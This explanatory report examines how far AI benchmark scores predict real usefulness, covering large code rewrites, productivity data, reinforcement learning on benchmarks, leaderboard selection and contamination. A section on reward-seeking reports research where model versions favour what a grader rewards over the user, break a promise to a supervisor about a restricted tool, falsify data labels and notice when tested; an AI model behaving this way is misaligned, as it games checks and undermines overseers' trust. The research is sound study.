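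The finished version passed Bun's whole test suite, which has more than a million checks, and no one had removed or skipped a test. It still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. The team fixed all of them, and the new version also fixed 128 faults in the old one. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but Willison, a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

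GitHub carried out a similar project on the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. GitHub replaced the software in stages, through 128 sets of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but the project also relied on human reviewers. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

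Neither project had a control group, and companies have little reason to publicise rewrites that fail. The claim that three engineers would have needed about a year is Sumner's own estimate. But three engineer-years is about 100 times as long as 11 days, so even if his estimate were ten times too high and the later fixes took him several more weeks, the saving would still be large.

In both rewrites, the old program already defined what the new one should do, an advantage most work lacks. Bun's tests also didn't depend on the programming language, so they could check the translation automatically. The final change added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 2,000 hours to review them, roughly a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but without the tests and automated reviews, checking could have used up much of the time saved.

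The rewrites are evidence that models that do well on coding benchmarks can also complete very large real projects when the requirements are precise and the results are easy to check. The employment lawyer's settlement letter is harder to check because there is no test suite with a million checks for it.

### What the productivity figures show

Any time AI saves on such projects is hard to see in national statistics. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that signs of higher US productivity from AI were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large". He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly. He also estimates that the boom in data centres and AI stocks has raised GDP by about 0.6%, but this comes from extra spending, which would raise GDP even if the models were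 useless.

Other economists interpret the same statistics differently. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*), and Furman puts the average since the end of 2019 at 2.1%. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma 2026) presents the optimistic view. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent increase disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. Economists at the Federal Reserve think the increase probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

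Company surveys are more positive, but they depend on people's impressions. Fortune (2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, who reported larger gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed says this is because the extra output takes time to appear. Executives may also overestimate the gains, since METR found that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

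National statistics would be a weak test of benchmarks even if everyone agreed on how to read them, because they depend on how many people use AI as well as on how much it helps them. In December 2025, 17% of US businesses reported using AI, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). Suppose these businesses accounted for 17% of all working hours and used AI for a tenth of their work, and that it halved the time needed. The saving across the economy would be

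0.17 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0085,

or less than 1% of working hours. Spread over three years, that is under 0.3 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in the economy. A model could be as useful as its scores suggest and still leave little trace in these figures.

### What did the benchmarks promise?

In a disagreement about this gap on Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks there, says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy far more than such models did. He thinks researchers repeatedly design a test to represent some broad ability, only for models to do very well on it and have a smaller practical effect than expected. Long, messy tasks may be hard to turn into benchmarks.

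Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team and co-wrote its review of work-based tests, replies that people expected too much. A high GPQA score, he argues, means that a model can answer self-contained science questions like those in GPQA, but it can't show how much the model would help a working scientist. He makes the same point about GDPval, a set of self-contained tasks whose name encourages people to expect an effect on GDP.

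Burnham is right that a narrow claim is safer, but it can still fail. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from real projects, but its tests, like those of APEX-SWE, passed inadequate work. Adamczewski's surprise is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it seems, because the economic effects he expected depended on the adoption of AI as well as its ability.

Both of them work on MirrorCode or similar benchmarks, which aim to make tests more like real use. In MirrorCode, a model has to recreate an existing program by reading its documentation and running the original, without seeing the source code. One program that models recreated has about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guesses that it would take an engineer several weeks without AI. Bun is more than 30 times as long, though Claude could see its code. In this case, the benchmark and the real project both show that models can do very long programming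 tasks if the requirements are exact.

Burnham also argues that benchmark progress foreshadowed something important, and points to the growth in AI companies' investment and revenue. Investment mostly reflects what people expect from AI. Revenue is better evidence, because customers who keep paying presumably find the models useful, but it doesn't show whether the models with the highest scores are the most useful.

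### Invalid scores and slow adoption

A benchmark can correctly predict how well a model does a task even if few firms use the model for that task, just as a driving test is still valid if a person who passes it never buys a car. Validity depends on how the model performs when people do use it, so slow adoption reduces the total benefit without making the score wrong.

In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news article on whether AI has really raised productivity, Furman divides companies into three groups. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale, some have become less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have already made marked gains. The article also quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who sees no AI miracle in the figures.

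But slow adoption can't explain the results in medicine or code review, because every participant in the three model groups used a model and the maintainers reviewed finished code. The table lists four possible reasons why a high score might bring little benefit, with an observation that would support each.

| Explanation | What one would observe | What it means for the score |
|---|---|---|
| The test omits standards that matter | Experts reject work that the benchmark passed | It overstates how much of the work is acceptable |
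| Person and model fail to exchange information | The model succeeds with all the facts, but its users do not | It may measure knowledge correctly but not help to users |
| Checking takes too long | The work is good, but users save little time overall | It may measure ability correctly but not economic value |
| Few people use the model | Those who use it gain, but the total effect is small | It can still be valid |

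The most informative evidence comes from people who use the model. An experimenter could give a random half of a firm's employees access to it for the kind of task the benchmark covers, then compare both groups on the quality of their final work and the time they spend, including checking. If the employees with access gain little despite the model's high score, the score does not predict usefulness for that job. If they gain a lot but most comparable firms have yet to try the model, the main obstacle is adoption. Comparing users of a high-scoring model with users of a lower-scoring one would also show whether the difference in scores matters in practice.

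Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be less convincing than an experiment, because the firms that adopt it first may be the best managed or have the most to gain. The experiment also has to last long enough for people to learn how to use the model. A firm that is still reorganising its work could show a loss in the first months and a gain a year later.

The explanations are also not always independent. A firm may have stopped using a model because its staff found the model's work poor or spent too long checking it. That firm looks the same in adoption statistics as one that has never tried the model. Asking firms why they don't use AI, and what happened if they tried it, would help tell them apart. If many had tried a high-scoring model on suitable tasks and given it up because of the quality of its work, low adoption would be evidence that the scores had misled them.

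## How does reinforcement learning turn a benchmark into a training target?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a December 2025 review that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become a major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). This kind of training needs tasks and an automatic way to mark them. Most benchmarks have both, so a developer can train a model on a benchmark, or on close imitations of it, with little extra work.

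### One training step

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training software compares the answers with one another. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a page of teaching material, describes a set-up with more than 100,000 problems and 16 to 64 answers to each. With a group of eight, one step goes as follows:

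1. The model answers the question eight times. The answers differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of the eight are right.
3. The software calculates each answer's *advantage*, (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is its reward, *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation. Here *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.
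4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

The right answers get the stronger push here because they are rare. If seven of the eight were right, each would get only +0.38, and the single wrong answer would get −2.65. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, the model would learn nothing from the question because every answer would have the same score. Training therefore works best on questions the model sometimes gets right. A developer whose model fails nearly all of Humanity's Last Exam has a reason to write easier questions of the same kind.

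The checker grades only the final answer. In the simplest form of this training, the score for that answer becomes the training signal for every step that led to it, including the bad ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

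A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question gets two of eight attempts right on average, and each lucky guess receives the same +1.73 as a careful derivation. Over many questions, the effects of luck largely cancel out. But if a model can recognize the correct option without solving the problem, perhaps because it is the only one without a unit, choosing it on that basis succeeds more often than chance, and training strengthens that habit along with the sound ones.

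### Why a benchmark can serve as a training environment

A training environment consists of tasks, any tools they require and an automatic grader. According to Karpathy, a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts at low cost and get an automatic reward for each. GPQA Diamond easily meets these conditions. A script already marks the answers, and each answer costs about one cent, so a group of eight costs less than a dime.

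In practice, "verifiable" is a looser term than it sounds. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, says an answer is verifiable if a deterministic procedure can label it right or wrong, typically in mathematics and code, but adds that developers can extend the idea to other fields. For example, a developer could use the verdicts of the model that marks Humanity's Last Exam as a training signal instead of reporting them as results. They could do the same with APEX-Agents, whose public tasks come with checklists that an AI judge can mark.

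Tests with human graders are harder to use as training targets because marking takes so long. At the average review time for the public GDPval tasks, an expert would need more than 14 hours to mark one group of eight answers. A developer could instead use an automatic grader like OpenAI's as a source of rewards, despite its disagreements with experts.

### Four routes from a published test to a better score

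Suppose the earlier exam question about the taxpayer who sold her house belongs to a published benchmark. A developer could use that benchmark in four ways to get a better score.

| Route | Example | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test's items | The model trains on this question, with $30,000 as the right answer | Yes, unless the benchmark's creators released the items for training |
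| Training on lookalike tasks | A program writes thousands of house-sale questions with other prices and dates | Usually not, but light rewording of the real items amounts to training on them |
| Building environments inspired by the test | The developer builds simulated tax cases because the benchmark has a tax section | No, this is ordinary practice |
| Choosing among versions by their score | The developer tests ten versions and releases the one with the best score | Usually not, but the test is no longer held-out |

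Training on the test items is the clearest violation, but it can happen by accident. Copies of a public test spread across the web, so a developer that collects web pages for pretraining may collect the answers too. Accidental training on the items makes the score as misleading as deliberate training does.

Lookalike tasks are harder to judge. A student who works through a hundred house-sale problems learns a real rule of tax law, and a model may too. Lookalikes become a problem when they copy the quirks of the test, such as its wording or the inclusion of every relevant fact. A private set of similar questions, like the one the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep, can reveal that a model has memorised the public answers, but not that it has trained on lookalikes, because that practice also helps with the private questions.

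Training environments inspired by a test can be very different from it. A simulated tax case with a client who forgets to mention her home office would teach a model much more than the exam question, even if the developer built the simulation only to improve the exam score.

If a developer picks the version of a model that scored best on a test and then publishes that score, the score is biased upwards, even if no version was trained on the test. Using a test to choose among versions is sensible, but a test is held out only if its items were unavailable for model selection as well as for training.

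### General ability, test-specific skill and luck

It helps to think of a benchmark score as the sum of three parts:

score = general ability + test-specific skill + noise.

General ability here means anything that also helps on other tasks of the kind the test is meant to represent. Test-specific skill, such as knowing the answer format or which mistakes the grader overlooks, helps only on this test and close copies of it. Noise is the luck of a particular run or set of questions. This division is a simplification, since many skills transfer to some tasks but not others. Nobody can tell from a single score how much each of the three parts contributed.

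A developer that hill-climbs on a benchmark changes the model repeatedly and keeps whatever raises the score. This rewards general ability, test-specific skill and luck. Reinforcement learning strengthens the first two, because either can make an answer right, and choosing the version with the highest score favours the one with the luckiest run. The result is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

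Suppose a developer tries ten changes to a model's training and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. The changes' effects on general ability have a standard deviation of 2 points, as do their effects on test-specific skill, and noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves, the total has a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen change will score on average about 4.6 points above the mean. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so the gain consists of about 2 points of general ability, 2 points of test-specific skill and half a point of noise.

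If the test has more quirks to exploit, the standard deviation for test-specific skill might be 4 points instead of 2. The winning change then scores about 7 points above the average, but only about 1.3 of those points come from general ability. The score rises more than before but the model improves less, because the developer has picked a change that mostly improves test-specific skill.

Retesting the winning version on new questions of the same kind would remove the gain from luck but not the gain from test-specific skill. The developer would need a different kind of test to detect that skill.

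### Picking the best of ten equal versions

Choosing by score can produce an apparent gain even when there is nothing to choose between. Imagine ten versions of a model that would each answer exactly 70% of an endless supply of questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the best version will score about 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points above the true level. The developer can then announce about 73%, although every version is a 70% model. With 27 versions, the expected gain is about 4 points.

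However, the errors are not independent when all ten versions answer the same 500 questions. Some of the 2-point standard error comes from which questions happened to be on the test. If the questions are a little easier than usual, every version's score rises, but the scores don't spread further apart.

Suppose all ten versions always get 300 of the 500 questions right and 100 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 100. They still average 70%, but their scores can differ only on those last 100 questions. The standard deviation of the number of correct answers is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or 1 percentage point. The best of the ten then looks only about 1.5 points better than average, half the earlier figure. If all ten versions always gave the same answers, there would be no gain.

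A developer can reduce the problem by using one set of questions to choose a version and another to report its score. On the second set, chance is no more likely to raise the chosen version's score than any other version's.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing a model version by its score involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Each version is tested on different prompts and against different opponents, so the chance errors in the versions' scores are much closer to independent than on a fixed exam. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

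Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard's organisers let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. No academic laboratory tested a private model in that period, and the researchers believe that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

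Customers also had no guarantee that they could use the version on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues support this point with press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick and a statement by the leaderboard's organisers. This may matter more to a buyer than the selection itself, because even an accurate score is of little use if it belongs to a different model.

Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so the number of versions doesn't show how much Meta gained. Nor is it evidence that Meta trained on test items. To measure the possible gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points each way, and four models from other developers fell between them. So luck alone could move a model several places up the table. Two different versions of a larger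 Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The paper also simulated the effect of private testing, but its figures conflict. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence, though it used only two.

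Private testing also lets developers collect the prompts that people send to their models and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, the researchers raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Most of that gain was evidently specific to that test, though it could still be valuable to a company whose customers send similar prompts.

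Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and said that this experience prompted the study. They have an interest in showing that larger rivals had an advantage, but they disclosed this interest, and the test with identical copies is easy to repeat. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

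### What Sutskever and Karpathy suspect

Few outsiders can see how a laboratory chooses its training environments. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that keep producing new ones. He thinks researchers take inspiration from benchmarks, often without meaning to, because they want their model to score well at release. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why they do well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in use. In his example, a coding model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

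Patel replied that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers" who concentrate too much on benchmarks. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Patel was joking that researchers do much the same when they pursue scores.

Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best in the world. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student will probably have the better career. The second student's result tells an employer more, because little of it can come from contest practice. For the same reason, a benchmark score is more informative when readers know how much similar training the model received, but developers rarely disclose this.

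In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy describes a "loss of trust in benchmarks" and writes that "training on the test set is a new art form". He says benchmarks are easy to train towards because, almost by design, their answers can be checked automatically. Teams at the laboratories inevitably build training environments close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, he says, and their models become very good in those areas without improving evenly elsewhere.

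Both men have worked at leading laboratories, so their suspicions deserve attention, but they name no company and give no figures. Sutskever also runs a company that is pursuing a different approach, so he has some reason to stress the weaknesses of the current one. Both made their comments in 2025, before Claude translated all of Bun into another programming language. That project would be hard to explain if years of training on coding tasks had taught models only to pass coding tests. The suspicion is more plausible for narrower skills and for small gains between releases.

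### When training towards a test is sound

Training towards a benchmark can be defended if the benchmark tests what users want, because a developer that pursues a higher score will then also make the model more useful. Few people object when a driving instructor makes learners practise the manoeuvres in the driving test, since drivers need them anyway.

The defence of training towards a benchmark is that a good one leaves little room for test-specific skill. Software projects come closest to this ideal. A program that passes a test suite as large as Bun's does most of what its users need, so training a model on thousands of different projects with test suites that thorough mostly teaches it to program.

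The newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *rl environments and rl for science*, calls GDPval the best example of a shift from testing abstract intelligence to testing real-world usefulness, though it finds the tasks skewed towards unusually specific digital work. A model trained towards GDPval will presumably produce better spreadsheets and reports, which is more useful to most firms than a better score on physics questions. The move to work-based benchmarks may therefore improve the models as well as how they are measured.

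The defence depends on the grader as much as on the tasks, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a developer used the Center for AI Safety's AI judge to assign rewards. That judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. Even if it passed every project that people accepted, about 65% of the rewards would go to work that a client would reject. Training would then teach the model to make more attractive pictures to accompany faulty 3D models.

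A flawed grader does less harm when the models it measures weren't trained against it. The same judge was still useful for ranking models, but it would become less useful if developers trained against it, because models would then differ in how well they exploited its blind spots.

A model trained on realistic settlement letters is a more promising choice for the employment lawyer than one trained on bar exam questions. But if the grader rewarded letters for sounding confident, the model might also have learned to sound sure of points that no court has decided. She can't tell whether the training helped her without knowing what the grader checked.

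### When a model learns what the grader rewards

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning the quirks of one test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

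Such cases are rare luck for a researcher, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants, and a reward-seeking model then behaves exactly like one that follows the user's intention. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. A summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the measure as

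grader gap = share using the style when the grader rewards it − share using the style when the grader rewards the opposite.

The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both preferences, 100 percentage points for one that always did what the grader rewarded, and −100 for one that always followed the user.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The gaps between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little, so the training did not simply make the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

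The same happened in a test of honesty, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

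These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used. The finding also may not hold for every model. In December 2026, vigji, a participant in an AI safety course, reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. One course project can't settle the matter, and the amount or variety of training may explain the difference, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

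If a model does seek reward, a benchmark score is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work, because most work, unlike a benchmark, has no grader that the model can identify. Højmark and colleagues make this argument about tests of alignment, where a high score could come from a model that behaves well or from one that behaves well only when it expects to be graded. The argument plausibly extends to tests of skill. A coding model that aims to satisfy automatic tests could write changes that pass them but fail a maintainer's review. Many of the changes in METR's study did so, although METR did not look for this cause.

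Models now often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the problem harder to study. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises its assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for the assessment and concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

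Researchers have begun to study why such habits spread during training, and a single group of eight answers can illustrate the basic mechanism. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. In four of them it reads the test file before writing anything, and three of those four pass. Only one of the other four passes. Half of all the attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts that began with the test file average +0.5 and the others −0.5. Training will therefore make reading the file more common, whether it helped by clarifying the task or by letting the model write code that satisfies only those tests.

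*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments about such traits that have so far been mostly qualitative. One of these, a hypothesis that came from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one of a thousand environments gets little practice, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them.

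If the hypothesis is right, it complicates one of the remedies Patel raised, which was to train models on a wider range of environments so that they learn more than how to win coding contests. Wider training should strengthen real competence, which also works across many environments, and leave less room for skills that fit a single test. But it could strengthen reward-seeking for the same reason, and a better average across many benchmarks would not show which of the two had grown.

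## How much of a score gain belongs only to the test?

*AI in 2025*, an editorial accompanying a yearly review of AI safety research, guesses that only about a quarter of that year's apparent progress was real growth in general ability. It splits the rest equally between hidden contamination, tuning to benchmarks and heavy reinforcement learning on a few narrow tasks, though its author has low confidence in the split. To measure this instead of guessing, a tester needs a second score that leaves out the test-specific part. *Inflation* here means the points a model would lose on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

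### How testers look for inflation

A tester can write a fresh test to the same specification as the old one and compare a model's scores on the two. This works only if the tests are equally hard, which takes a lot of effort to establish. The comparison also can't detect practice on similar tasks, because that practice helps on both tests.

Organisers can avoid the difficulty problem by splitting one pool of questions at random and publishing only part of it. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance. Humanity's Last Exam has such a private part. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the private questions to the company that runs it, and outsiders can't check unpublished questions.

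A yearly exam provides new questions published after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised them, but one year's exam may be harder than another's, and the questions remain unseen only until developers next collect training data.

Testers can also look for memorised questions directly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, searched the models' training data for eight-word sequences from benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, and the search would have missed paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders, who usually can't see the training data, can hide part of a test question and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus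 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three restored the missing text much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. Such checks can show that a model has probably seen a test, but not how many points it gained as a result.

### Comparing the drops of two models

Suppose model A scores 90% on an old public test and 80% on a fresh one, while model B scores 84% and 82%. It is tempting to conclude that 10 points of A's old score were inflation, but the fresh test may simply be harder. If it is *d* points harder for every model, then

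drop = inflation + *d*.

| The fresh test is | A's inflation | B's inflation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points easier | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| equally hard | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 points harder | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 points harder | 0 | −8 | 8 |

The value of *d* changes both estimates equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Having seen a test should not make a model worse at it, so B's inflation is at least zero. The fresh test is then at most 2 points harder, and A's inflation is at least 8 points. The comparison can't measure how much inflation the two models share.

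The subtraction assumes that a harder test lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. Alternatively, we can assume that it cuts every model's odds of a right answer by the same proportion. B's odds fell from 5.25 (84 to 16) to 4.56 (82 to 18). The same proportional fall would take A from 90% to 88.7%, leaving 8.7 points of its drop unexplained instead of 8.

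Chance matters more than this choice. If the four scores vary independently and each test has 1,000 questions, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points and is very unlikely to be luck. With 200 questions per test, the standard error is about 5 points, and luck could well explain the difference.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a school mathematics test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI took great care to match difficulty. They wanted a new version of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, that models had not seen. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and had to produce a problem with a set number of steps. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K, which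 left 1,205 in the new test, GSM1k.

Several checks suggested that GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. Two early language models that could not have been trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

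The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Models with inflated scores could still have real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

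The leading models may have done well because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Top models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from memorising some of them. So if a model shows no drop on an easy test, that is weak evidence that its scores on harder tests are sound.

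### Models from 2025 and 2026

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) takes its questions from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the May 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024. Open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher, so the 2025 exam was probably not harder, and the leading models fell roughly 5 to 7 points relative to the open models. With only 190 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so this difference could be partly chance. It is also small compared with the leading models' advantage over the open ones, which was still 28 to 37 points on the 2025 questions.

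Drops on recent coding tests are larger. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to software, among the likely successors to the SWE-bench family. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the automatic tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the changed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

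The team takes these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign of overfitting. However, a changed requirement can also make a task harder, and the two models' scores fell by similar amounts. With only 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference is far too small to show that Kimi's score is the more inflated. A model trained before DeepSWE existed would be a useful comparison, as the two early models were for GSM1k.

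Output that includes a rule the model was never given is stronger evidence. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent rules from the hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task is to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When K3.1 Pro was prompted to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, even though the instructions don't contain any. Some cases may be false alarms, because a musician could guess sensible ranges and an automatic judge did the counting. But these would affect both versions, so they don't easily explain the difference.

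*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four public base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. The team gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced other questions and answers from the same tests. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. It even copied a typing error in one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

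The team then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

This adjustment is too severe to estimate ability. On GSM8K, it cut the score of Baidu's ERNIE from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so the model answered about 86% of those correctly. If the leaked questions are about as hard as the others, the inflation is closer to 5 points than 74. It could be larger, because the check counts only exact copies and the model may have partly memorized some of the other questions. There is very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on these tests, but the evidence is not very strong that it is the weakest of the four models.

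### Gains from random rewards

Inflation can also mislead researchers who compare training methods. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba. They kept the training questions the same and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The table shows how much the model's accuracy rose on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems.

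| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. This result mostly did not hold in other model families. Llama and OLMo models usually showed no improvement or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct ones.

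The effect also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, substitutes for correct rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

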